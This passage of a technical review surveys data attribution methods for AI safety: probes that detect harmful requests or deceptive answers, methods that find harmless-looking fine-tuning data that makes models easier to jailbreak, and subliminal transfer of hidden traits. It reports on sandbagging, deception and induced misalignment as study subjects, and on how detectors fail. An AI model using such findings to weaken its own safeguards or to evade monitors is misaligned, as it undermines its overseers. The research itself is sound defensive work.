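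This probe flagged harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate, which suggests that its low detection rate was not just due to a misplaced cut-off. A misplaced cut-off would matter little for attribution, which needs only the order of the examples. A similar probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the HarmBench requests and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, so it did worse than chance at that cut-off.

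Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests and keeping the rest of the wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became a question about making bread. Llama's probe still flagged about 79 per cent of one such set as harmful, but only 4 per cent after a language model rephrased the same harmless requests. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier based on word counts did almost as well as the probes on familiar data.

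Although these probes use requests and most attribution scores use responses, the same weakness could affect a ranking. If a direction is computed from harmful examples that are mostly step-by-step instructions, it may give high scores to recipes and repair guides.

Some deception probes rank responses in the wrong order when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* tested five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets of honest and deceptive responses. The average ROC-AUC was about 0.9 when a probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, but 0.468 when it was tested on a different one. Transfer was worst for probes trained on role-playing dialogues and tested on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers to a test. Their ROC-AUC ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually ranked honest responses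 as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

Those five results lower the average, but the other 25 still average only about 0.52. The reversal may come from a difference in format, since the role-playing data are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers.

Training on more varied data seems to help a lot. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 collections of attacks and ordinary chats, each time leaving one out of training and testing on it. Even on two of the harder collections, the probe on Llama reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.8. They cite earlier work in which classifiers' ROC-AUC fell moderately, by 0.08 to 0.16, on collections not used in training.

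David and Fomin improved their probes further by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify it. Reading the activations at the end of that instruction raised Llama's average ROC-AUC by 3.8 points. An instruction to choose between two meaningless labels, A and B, raised it by 3.6 points. Such an instruction would be easy to add to training examples before scoring them, but a gain this small would not correct a probe that ranks them in reverse order.

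Probes trained on short inputs can also do poorly on long ones, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found. One likely reason is averaging activations across tokens, which Goodfire's probe also does. If 20 tokens of a 2,000-token response are harmful, and each projects 10 units further along the direction than the rest, the average projection rises by only 0.1. One of the paper's probes keeps the highest-scoring tokens instead, which worked better on long inputs. The probes still needed varied training data to generalise broadly.

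They also combined a probe with a language model that judged only the cases where the probe was unsure. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, and it ran the language model on less than 10 per cent of inputs. A developer could screen training data in the same way, with a judge reading only the examples near the probe's cut-off.

A probe is easier to test for attribution than for monitoring, because the developer already has the dataset to be scored and can check the probe on a sample of it, while a monitor has to handle requests that nobody has seen yet. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples, the standard error of the ROC-AUC is at most about 0.06, which is small enough to reveal a reversed ranking. But if harmful examples are as rare as toxic ones are in OpenAssistant, finding 50 at random would mean reading about 2,000 examples.

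## Which methods find data that looks harmless but weakens safety?

A chat model can become easier to jailbreak after fine-tuning on ordinary requests for recipes, travel tips or sums. No single example needs to be harmful in content, so reading the data or running a toxicity classifier may not reveal the cause. Gradient-based and representation-based attribution methods can both find some of the responsible examples. Methods based on activations did better than gradients in the broadest direct comparison, but the gradient method tested was an early one that uses only the start of each response. A newer gradient method has since beaten that one, but the paper introducing it doesn't compare it with any activation-based filter.

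### A hundred harmless examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, first tried to pick out the examples that do this damage. They used two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which initially complied with none of 520 harmful test requests. After removing openly malicious entries by keyword, they chose 100 examples from a dataset, fine-tuned the model on them for five passes and repeated the test. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

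They chose the examples in two ways. The first was RepSim, with ten harmful question-and-answer pairs as the test cases. The second compared gradients, rescaled to a common length and computed over only the first ten tokens of each response, which usually settle whether the model refuses. It also used refusals as a second reference:

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g(z) is the gradient for example z, g_harm is the average gradient for the ten harmful answers, and g_safe is the average gradient for refusals of the same ten requests. The table gives the attack success rate (%) after training on 100 examples, and includes GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

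| How the 100 examples were chosen | Alpaca | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.0 | 8.2 | 41.0 |
| Highest-ranked by hidden states | 71.0 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
| Highest-ranked by gradients | 66.5 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| Lowest-ranked by hidden states | not reported | not reported | 47.3 |
| Lowest-ranked by gradients | 3.8 | 17.5 | 19.4 |

The paper's best-known result, a rise from 13 to over 70 per cent, came from hidden states, although later work sometimes credits it to gradients. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave only 65.8 per cent.

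On GSM8K, however, the hidden-state ranking was reversed, and He and colleagues conclude that gradients are more consistent across datasets. The evidence from Dolly is weaker than it looks because the gradient result had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. When the team trained the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat on the same two selections, the rates were also almost equal, at 63.1 per cent for hidden states and 64.3 per cent for gradients.

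Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions. On Alpaca, the examples ranked highest by hidden states were all lists, such as five ways to motivate yourself. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, the attack success rate rose from 13.0 to 55.5 per cent, so the format alone evidently accounts for much of the harm. One explanation they offer is that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a response, and lists teach the model to begin with "1." instead of "I'm sorry".

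List formatting may also explain why RepSim did so well on Alpaca. Harmful answers are often numbered steps, so a score based on text similarity will pick out lists, and GSM8K contains few of them.

### Does the refusal reference matter more than the gradient?

The comparison wasn't quite even, because only the gradient score used refusals. When gradients used only harmful answers as a reference, the 100 highest-ranked examples gave an attack success rate of 46.6 per cent on Alpaca and 4.9 per cent on Dolly, while the lowest-ranked examples gave higher rates of 53.1 and 47.9 per cent. RepSim, which also used only harmful answers, beat gradients on both datasets under this condition.

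A harmful answer and a refusal of the same request share a subject and a prompt, so subtracting an example's similarity to the refusals from its similarity to the harmful answers removes much of the effect of what they share. Suppose one example has a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful answers and 0.28 to the refusals, while another has 0.10 and −0.05. The first ranks higher on similarity to the harmful answers alone, but the second ranks higher after the subtraction, with a score of 0.15 against 0.02. He and colleagues didn't try the same subtraction with hidden states, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from gradients and how much from the subtraction.

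### Projecting onto a compliance direction

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build this contrast into an activation-based score in *DataShield*. They first found that after benign fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its activations on harmful requests had moved towards compliance. This suggests that fine-tuning made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests without removing its ability to distinguish them.

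To build the compliance direction v, they took 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and computed the mean difference in activations. They chose the layer where the contrast between the two kinds of answer accounted for the largest share of the variation along v. The score is a shortcut version of Projection Difference:

score(z) = v · [a(x, y) − a_last(x)]

The term a_last(x) is the activation at the last token of the prompt. It stands in for the model's own response, which saves generating one for every example. Zhang and colleagues support this shortcut with a correlation above 0.9 between average scores and judged compliance across several datasets. But those datasets consisted of clear acceptances and clear refusals, so the correlation is little evidence of how well the shortcut ranks ordinary answers, nearly all of which comply.

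The filtering results are better evidence. The team took 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the 20% that each method ranked as riskiest, and fine-tuned models on the rest. The competing methods included He and colleagues' gradient method and LARF, an earlier activation-based method that also compares examples with both harmful and safe references. The table gives attack success rates (%) on a set of direct harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 11.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

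| Filter | Llama 3.1, Alpaca | Llama 3.1, Dolly | Qwen2.5, Alpaca | Qwen2.5, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 80.5 | 61.8 | 78.5 |
| Gradients (He and colleagues) | 52.0 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 56.5 |
| LARF | 39.5 | 50.3 | 34.8 | 52.3 |
| DataShield | 32.5 | 47.0 | 26.8 | 51.3 |

The table leaves out Llama 3 8B because some of its results look like a copying error. On Dolly, the three rates reported for the gradient filter are identical to those for Qwen2.5 with no filter.

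Both activation-based filters beat the gradient filter in every column. DataShield also ranked 10,000 examples in half an hour, compared with three and a half hours for the gradient method. The contrast with refusals can't explain the gap in safety, since all three methods use it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the ten-token limit, because the part of a harmless-looking answer that weakens safety may come later. That is plausible, but they didn't test gradients computed over whole responses. They also don't report results for random deletions in this test or whether the filtered models remained useful.

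DataShield's ranking also worked for the safest examples. After training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that DataShield ranked safest, Llama 3 8B complied with 2.0 per cent of the direct requests, down from 12.8 per cent before any fine-tuning. After training on the 1,000 that the gradient method ranked safest, it complied with 55.5 per cent, compared with 37.0 per cent for a random 1,000.

The examples DataShield ranks as risky tend to be long answers to open questions, such as an essay on parenting, while the safe ones are mostly short, such as the answer to whether cats have wings. The direction may therefore partly measure length, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the simple control of choosing the longest answers. Dolly also contains some examples that aren't harmless. One top-ranked example explains how to fake a fever by holding a thermometer to a light bulb. On Llama 3, the 1,000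 Dolly examples that a content classifier rated riskiest raised attack success to 82.5 per cent, not far below the 91.0 per cent for DataShield's selection.

(A different paper with the same name, *DataShield* (2026), combines safety-related subspaces from three models. Its method can exclude risky segments of a response from the training loss, so the rest of the example stays in use.)

### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

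The strongest result for gradients comes from a much larger dataset. Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF, their compressed-gradient method, to compare every example in Tulu 3 with 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They grouped the unsafe responses into clusters so that an example could score highly by resembling one kind of harm. They then removed the highest-scoring 20 per cent of examples from Tulu 3 to create SafeTulu.

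They then trained four models on it and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. The alternatives were to remove a fifth of the data at random, according to a language-model judge's safety grades, or with He and colleagues' gradient method. The table shows GCG's success rate in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

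| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random removal | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Gradients (He and colleagues) | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

Reddy and colleagues describe this as a reduction of up to 22 per cent. That is the relative reduction for Qwen, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell by 40 per cent in relative terms, but that is 4.7 points, and removing data at random lowered it by 2.0. Against ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches a harmful goal through a series of innocent-looking questions, SafeTulu lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 points, and most attacks that worked before still worked.

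The safer models lost little ability. On tests of knowledge, instruction following, maths, coding and medicine, the two Llama models and Olmo stayed within about two points of the versions trained on all the data. Qwen gained 9 points on instruction following, but it also gained 8 when examples were removed at random, so the choice of examples probably explains little of that gain. The models also did not consistently refuse harmless requests more often.

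Removing more data helped only up to a point. For Llama 3.2 1B, when gradients selected the data to remove, GCG's success rate fell steadily to 30.3 per cent as the share removed rose to 20 per cent, but climbed back to 39.0 per cent when 40 per cent was removed. When a content judge selected the data, the lowest success rate was 35.0 per cent, with 10 per cent removed. Gradients seem to find a larger pool of damaging examples than the judge does, though the difference between the two methods at 10 per cent removed was within the margin of error.

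The removed examples included a disproportionate number of failed Python runs, simple requests to write a function, and arithmetic word problems. The filter more often kept algebra and calculus. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that these are only correlations. Nobody has retrained a model with just one of these categories removed, such as the failed Python runs.

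The filter also removed about 40 per cent of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, twice the average rate, although Tulu 3 includes these subsets to teach safe behaviour. One removed example is a request about illegal pornography followed by a one-sentence refusal. Comparing examples only with unsafe answers could easily cause this mistake, since the refusal and the unsafe answers are about the same subject. Safety improved anyway, perhaps because enough refusals remained. Subtracting each example's similarity to refusals might keep more of them. The method from He et al. does this and performed worse here, but it also differs from SimpleLoRIF in other ways, including the ten-token limit.

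Reddy and colleagues discuss DataShield but did not test any activation-based filter. SafeTulu and DataShield each beat the same older gradient method, but on different data and against different attacks, so the published results don't establish which is better. Running DataShield on Tulu 3 would help settle this and take fairly little compute.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

Someone who knows to look for lists and eager answers can see them, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a trait can also pass through data with no visible relation to it. In the main experiment, a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to prefer owls too. Broad misalignment can spread in the same way. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start out as the same model.

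A content classifier can't detect this data, and checking for resemblance to a harmful answer doesn't help either. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the link between owls and particular numbers is mostly an accidental by-product of one model's weights. When they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, the transfer grew stronger, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the noise should have weakened a link based on meaning.

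It isn't clear how often this would matter in ordinary training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that transfer weakens as LoRA's matrices get larger, and that full fine-tuning needs orders of magnitude more data than LoRA with the smallest matrices. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that traits also transferred under full fine-tuning, from teachers biased by a vector added to their activations.

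Hadley and Gultepe also came closest to comparing the two families on such data. They gave some teachers an animal preference by adding a vector to their activations, and others by using a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). They then ran the unmodified model on 512 number sequences from a biased teacher and 512 from an unbiased one, and compared the average activations. Because the unbiased sequences came from the unmodified model, this is in effect Projection Difference averaged over a dataset. For the teachers biased by a vector, the difference in activations showed no similarity to that vector.

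The average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, ∇ₐL(z) in the derivation of the projection scores, did show a similarity, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. Projection scores save compute by replacing this gradient with a difference in activations, and here that replacement lost the similarity. This is probably because a teacher's bias only slightly changes how often it produces each number. The activation on "483" is much the same whether or not the teacher was biased, but the gradient also depends on the probability the model assigned to "483".

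This isn't yet a way to find bad examples. The signal appeared in averages over a dataset, and Hadley and Gultepe knew which animal vectors to compare it with. They write that they would probably have missed the signal without those vectors. For teachers biased by a system prompt, they found no signal in either activations or gradients.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, are more optimistic about prompted teachers. They measured how the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations and found that the student learns a similar shift. Hadley and Gultepe derived their animal vectors from requests such as "Tell me about owls", so they may have used the wrong direction. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because they also failed to learn a working vector directly from the prompted data. The two teams mostly used different models,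 which may also contribute.

Blank and colleagues find that gradients on data from teachers biased with a vector have a small but consistent component along that vector. Plain gradient descent failed to pass the vector on because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. Adam, which scales each weight's step separately, did pass it on. Their experiments don't test attribution, but if the same holds there, plain gradient dot products would miss the signal and LESS, which uses Adam's steps, might catch it.

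Output probabilities have given the clearest detection so far. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), the prompted teacher that generates the data is the original model with an extra instruction. On average, no other instruction makes the teacher's outputs more probable, so one can search for the instruction that best predicts the data. The paper's method, SALVE, first tunes artificial token vectors to lower the loss on the dataset. It then prompts the model to put those vectors into words, building the text sentence by sentence and keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

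SALVE recovered instructions from number sequences generated by teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of 20 instructions named the right animal. An earlier method that also puts learned vectors into words got 17 right, while seven other kinds of prompt search got none. SALVE also worked on data from which the student model had learned almost nothing, so it can flag a dataset that would be harmless under one training recipe but harmful under another.

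SALVE describes a dataset and doesn't rank its examples, but Hu and colleagues also use a score that does. Logit-Linear Selection, a method by Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues, measures how much an instruction s increases a model's preference for the preferred response y⁺ over the rejected one y⁻:

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

The method needs only forward passes. Hu and colleagues gave it an instruction to be an evil AI and used it to pick 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset. The selected pairs appear unrelated to the instruction, yet DPO on them made several models more misaligned, including models from different families than the scoring model. SALVE then recovered an instruction that revealed the trait in at least one of three runs for almost every model tested. On random pairs, it nearly always returned something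 generic.

A developer could use SALVE to recover an instruction from a suspicious dataset, then use Logit-Linear Selection to find the pairs that agree with it most. Hu and colleagues don't try this, and all their datasets were built to carry a hidden trait. None of these studies ranks individual subliminal examples with both a gradient-based and a representation-based score, deletes the top-ranked examples from each ranking, and retrains the model.

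## Do the two families pick the same examples?

On ordinary fine-tuning data, gradient-based and representation-based scores mostly rank the training examples differently. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to save compute by shortlisting examples with a fast score and computing a slower one only for those. The disagreement doesn't show which family is right, since the two may measure different things.

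### Twelve methods on the same documents

Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve attribution methods. Four use gradients, either raw, scaled to equal length, adjusted as in LESS, or corrected for curvature as in DataInf. Three, including RepSim, use the model's internal states. Two use separate text-embedding models, which turn a text into a vector that reflects its meaning, and three count shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets (general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and facts) and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

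They measured agreement in three ways. The first, similarity of representations, is high when two methods treat the same documents as alike. The second, rank correlation, compares the order in which two methods place all the documents for a given test case. The third, pairwise prediction, uses one method's scores to predict which of two documents the other method would rank higher. They tested this on 2,000 random pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

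Suppose one method ranks four documents in the order A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. The rank correlation is 0.6, and the methods agree on four of the six pairs, or 67 per cent. If both methods also treat A and B as near-copies of each other, and do the same for C and D, their representations will look very similar despite the different orders.

Pairwise accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 0.65 only between word-counting and text-embedding methods, neither of which uses the fine-tuned model. No pairing of a gradient method with a hidden-state method exceeded 0.65. Rank correlations between families were also weak, even on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. These patterns changed little across base models.

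Methods within the same family can also disagree. On general instruction data, pairwise accuracy between the LESS-style gradients and the curvature-corrected ones was only 0.56, 11 to 20 points lower than on the other datasets.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that two methods can agree on which of two examples matters more even when their full rankings barely correlate. This seems inconsistent with how they predicted the second method's choices. For each test case, they fitted a logistic regression with a single weight on the difference between the first method's scores. This model can only keep or reverse the first method's order, so the rank correlation for that test case almost determines its accuracy. More likely, some methods agree on some test cases and give roughly opposite orders on others, which cancels out in the average correlation. The regression can correct a reversed order because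 it was fitted to some of the second method's rankings. A developer who has only the scores that take less compute can't make this correction.

Their practical advice, to use methods from the same family when one pre-selects examples for the other, holds under either reading. But they didn't retrain any models, so their results don't show which family better predicts influence. They also drew documents at random, and most of these probably have little to do with a given test case, so their order is mostly noise. The families might agree better on the few examples that matter. When Schoenegger and Roth read the closest matches, raw gradients, RepSim and one of the text-embedding models all tended to group refusals with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the subjects were unrelated.

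### Does the choice of target matter more than the gradient?

All twelve methods compare training documents with a test text. Kowal and colleagues also used a concept direction as the target, and they report how the scores correlated on their four half-flawed datasets. Concept Influence, Vector Filter and Projection Difference all use this direction, and their scores nearly always correlated more strongly with one another than the last two did with influence functions. So changing the target of a gradient-based score from a test answer to a concept brings it closer to scores that use no gradients.

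The correlation between Concept Influence and influence functions was 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except medical advice, which means one score accounts for only 14 to 20 per cent of the variation in the other. Since the two methods differ only in their target, the choice of target evidently matters a lot.

It is harder to say whether the target matters more than the gradient. Kowal and colleagues interpret the correlations as evidence that gradient-based and projection scores capture two different notions of influence, but they tested gradients with both a concept and a test answer as the target, and activations only with a concept. The missing case is RepSim, which compares activations with a test answer. If RepSim ranked the data more like influence functions than like the projections, that would be good evidence that the target matters more.

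The correlations may also overstate how much any two methods agree about influence. Two scores that both separate the flawed half of a dataset from the sound half will correlate for that reason alone. If each score is on average two standard deviations higher for flawed examples, and the scores are otherwise unrelated, their correlation across the whole dataset is 0.5. Computing the correlations within the flawed half would show whether the methods agree on which flawed examples do the most harm.

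### Grouping examples by feature

Kowal and colleagues also looked at what the top-ranked examples have in common. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the activation features in each training example, grouped the examples by feature, and added up the influence of the examples in each group.

One comparison used a Qwen model fine-tuned on the opinions dataset. When asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon on the black market and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The top features for influence functions included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while those for Concept Influence included slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality. With Concept Influence, the influence came mostly from flawed examples. This fits the idea that a concept target depends less on the incidental content of one answer.

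The top Concept Influence feature also scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top feature for influence functions, which Kowal and colleagues take as a sign of better targeting. But the scores have different units, since influence functions estimate a change in loss and Concept Influence estimates a change in activation. Doubling the length of the direction vector would double every Concept Influence score without changing the ranking. A fairer comparison would use each feature's share of its method's total influence.

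Retraining gives better evidence. Kowal and colleagues deleted groups of examples feature by feature, starting with the most influential features, and retrained the model. Deletions guided by Concept Influence changed the "evil" score more than those guided by influence functions, and the difference was largest when between 25 and 80 per cent of the data was removed. This way of filtering is coarse, since the top fifth of the features covered 70 per cent of the training examples for Concept Influence and about 50 per cent for influence functions. Adding up influence also favours features active in many examples, so a common feature with a weak effect can have a high total.

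### Stating a fact and teaching it

Tracing facts is a simpler case where two reasonable rankings disagree. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences and tested whether attribution methods could find the sentences behind newly learned facts. A method scored 1 if its top result stated the fact, 0.5 if the first such sentence came second, and so on. Hidden states averaged 0.64, and TracIn averaged 0.49, or 0.62 with checkpoints from before fine-tuning. BM25, an old search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, scored 0.78 without using the model.

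Word overlap explains much of this. Akyürek and colleagues got the best results from hidden states taken from the model's embedding layer, before any context enters, which suggests that hidden states were also largely matching words. The researchers then invented facts about entities with several names, such as "4-entity" and "IV-entity", so that a question and its evidence could use different words. On these facts, TracIn and hidden states scored almost 1, and BM25 scored 0.88.

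Both tests assume that the right example is a sentence that states the fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) questioned that assumption in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They searched all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion weights. For each method, they took one further training step on each of the ten top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. The methods included TrackStar, their own gradient-based method, which corrects for curvature and scales gradients to equal length, and Gecko, a text-embedding model.

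| Method | Finds passages that state the fact (0 to 1) | Rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.34 | 2.11 |

On a smaller set of Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90. Many of the influential passages seem to help the model guess. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, whose name may have made an Ethiopian city more likely. Others looked irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement for a question about Cadillac.

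The comparison favours gradients, though, because a single training step closely matches what a gradient dot product estimates. The model had also finished training, so another step on a sentence stating a fact it already knew would change little, even if it had learned the fact from such sentences. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) partly answers this objection by retraining. Its method shifts the model towards and away from a generated text and ranks training examples by how their own losses change. Retraining without its top-ranked examples hurt the model's predictions of the text more than retraining without those chosen by BM25 or Gecko.

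Removing the sentences that state a fact from the training data can have little effect on accuracy. When Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, accuracy fell from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. For the facts that only the model trained on the full data learned, 19 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both parts and 66 per cent mentioned only one. Some of the sentences that mentioned only one part may have taught the model which answers are common.

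Some of the disagreement comes from faults in the gradient scores. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. BM25 reliably found the responsible documents, RepSim did badly throughout, and most gradient-based methods failed. EK-FAC found 70 per cent of the responsible documents when each fact had one document, but only 45 per cent when each had 50.

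Yu and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. A document's score combines all its tokens, although only a few express the fact. And the usual loss gives those few tokens very small gradients once the model has learned them. If p is the probability of the correct token, then:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log [p/(1 − p)])

At p = 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is only a hundredth as long as the gradient of the log-odds loss. In one test, a plain gradient dot product found 1 per cent of the documents with the usual loss and 35 per cent with the log-odds loss. It found 100 per cent when the log-odds loss was combined with keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

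The factor 1 − p lowers the scores of tokens the model already predicts well, which it has little left to learn from. Removing the factor makes sense in this experiment because the model could only have learned the facts from these documents. In ordinary fine-tuning data, removing it could inflate the scores of tokens that the model predicted well from the start. But Yu and colleagues found that log-odds also improved retraining results on Akyürek and colleagues' real facts for every method they tested, so the benefit isn't limited to invented facts.

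Word matching remains useful for finding where a phrase appears. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds exact matches between a model's output and trillions of words of its training data in real time. A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without it.

### A cheap score that does follow gradients

In-context probing places a training example in the prompt, ahead of a test question, and checks whether this raises the probability of the correct answer. The example's score is the share of test questions where the probability rises. The method needs neither gradients nor access to the model's weights. It is based on theoretical work showing that, in a simplified transformer, an example in the prompt changes the output in the same way as a small training update.

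Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, compared these scores with gradient dot products. When both the training examples and the test questions came from Alpaca, the rank correlation was 0.73 for Pythia-1B and 0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B. Models fine-tuned on the examples each method scored highest also performed about equally well. But when the training data were question-answering tasks or raw text, the correlations were between 0.07 and 0.21.

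In those cases, the gradient scores still correlated well with the effect of a real training step on each example (0.63 to 0.88), but putting an example in the prompt no longer had the same effect as training on it. In-context probing therefore seems a poor substitute for gradients when harmful data and harmful behaviour lie in different domains.

It can also take more compute than the gradients it replaces, because the model has to process every training example with every test question. For 52,000 examples and 100 questions, it needs 5.2 million forward passes, while computing all the gradients takes about as much arithmetic as 156,000 forward passes. Its main advantage is that it works on models whose weights are private, provided the developer can see output probabilities.

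### Shortlisting with one score and re-ranking with another

Researchers often save compute by using a fast score to shortlist examples and computing gradients only for those. Grosse and colleagues did this in some of their experiments, using a version of BM25 to choose 10,000 passages per query. They warn that this step significantly biases the results. If two queries have different influential passages, the cause may be the word matching rather than the model.

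The less the two scores agree, the more of the top gradient-scored examples a shortlist will miss. Suppose both scores follow bell curves, and a developer shortlists the top tenth of the data by the cheap score. If the scores agree on 75 per cent of pairs, the shortlist will contain about 80 per cent of the top 1 per cent of examples by gradient score. At 65 per cent agreement, it will contain just under half of them, and at 55 per cent about a fifth. Schoenegger and Roth found less than 65 per cent agreement between hidden states and gradients, so a shortlist from RepSim would probably miss most of the examples with the highest gradient scores.

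In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) measured this loss on a BERT model that classifies how pairs of sentences relate. They shortlisted the training examples whose final-layer representations were closest to the test case, then computed influence functions for those. A shortlist of 50,000 out of about 390,000 examples contained close to 60 per cent of the most influential ones, and a shortlist of 5,000 contained about 20 per cent. They estimated that random shortlists of the same sizes would have contained around 15 and 1.5 per cent. Similarity is therefore much better than chance at choosing candidates, but it misses a large share of the most influential examples.

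The method's best-known result, an 80-fold speedup, used a shortlist of 1,000, which presumably missed even more. A longer shortlist would have added little time. On four GPUs, a search took 1.5 minutes with 1,000 candidates and 2.4 minutes with 10,000, because much of the time goes into the curvature correction for the test case. At that rate, 50,000 candidates would take about six and a half minutes, compared with over two hours for the full search on one GPU.

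The shortlist was still useful even though it missed many top examples. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the model further on influential examples found this way, and its accuracy on a difficult test set rose about 2.5 points more than with their baseline. The missing examples matter more to a developer who wants to delete the causes of a harmful behaviour, since those left in the data may be enough to sustain it. Akyürek and colleagues' results don't measure how many true sources a shortlist would miss, because they guaranteed that every true source was among the candidates. The *FastIF* test also doesn't involve a domain gap, where similarity is least likely to find the right candidates.

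One alternative is to make the first stage imitate gradients, as *Influcoder* (2026) does by training a small text encoder to reproduce the similarities between them. The encoder gets extra training on highly influential examples because most candidates have little influence on any query. Another alternative is to drop the shortlist and search the whole corpus using compressed gradients. Chang and colleagues did this, although the stored gradients took up 87 TB. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, so a shortlist usually saves little there.

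Re-ranking also helps only if the gradient score is more accurate than the representation score. In the planted-data tests where RepSim far outperformed influence functions, re-ranking RepSim's shortlist with influence functions would probably have moved harmful examples down. A developer can check for both problems by adding a few hundred random examples to the shortlist. If many of them get high gradient scores, the first stage is missing many examples that the gradient method would rank highly, and reading the high-scoring random examples should help show whether their scores are reliable.
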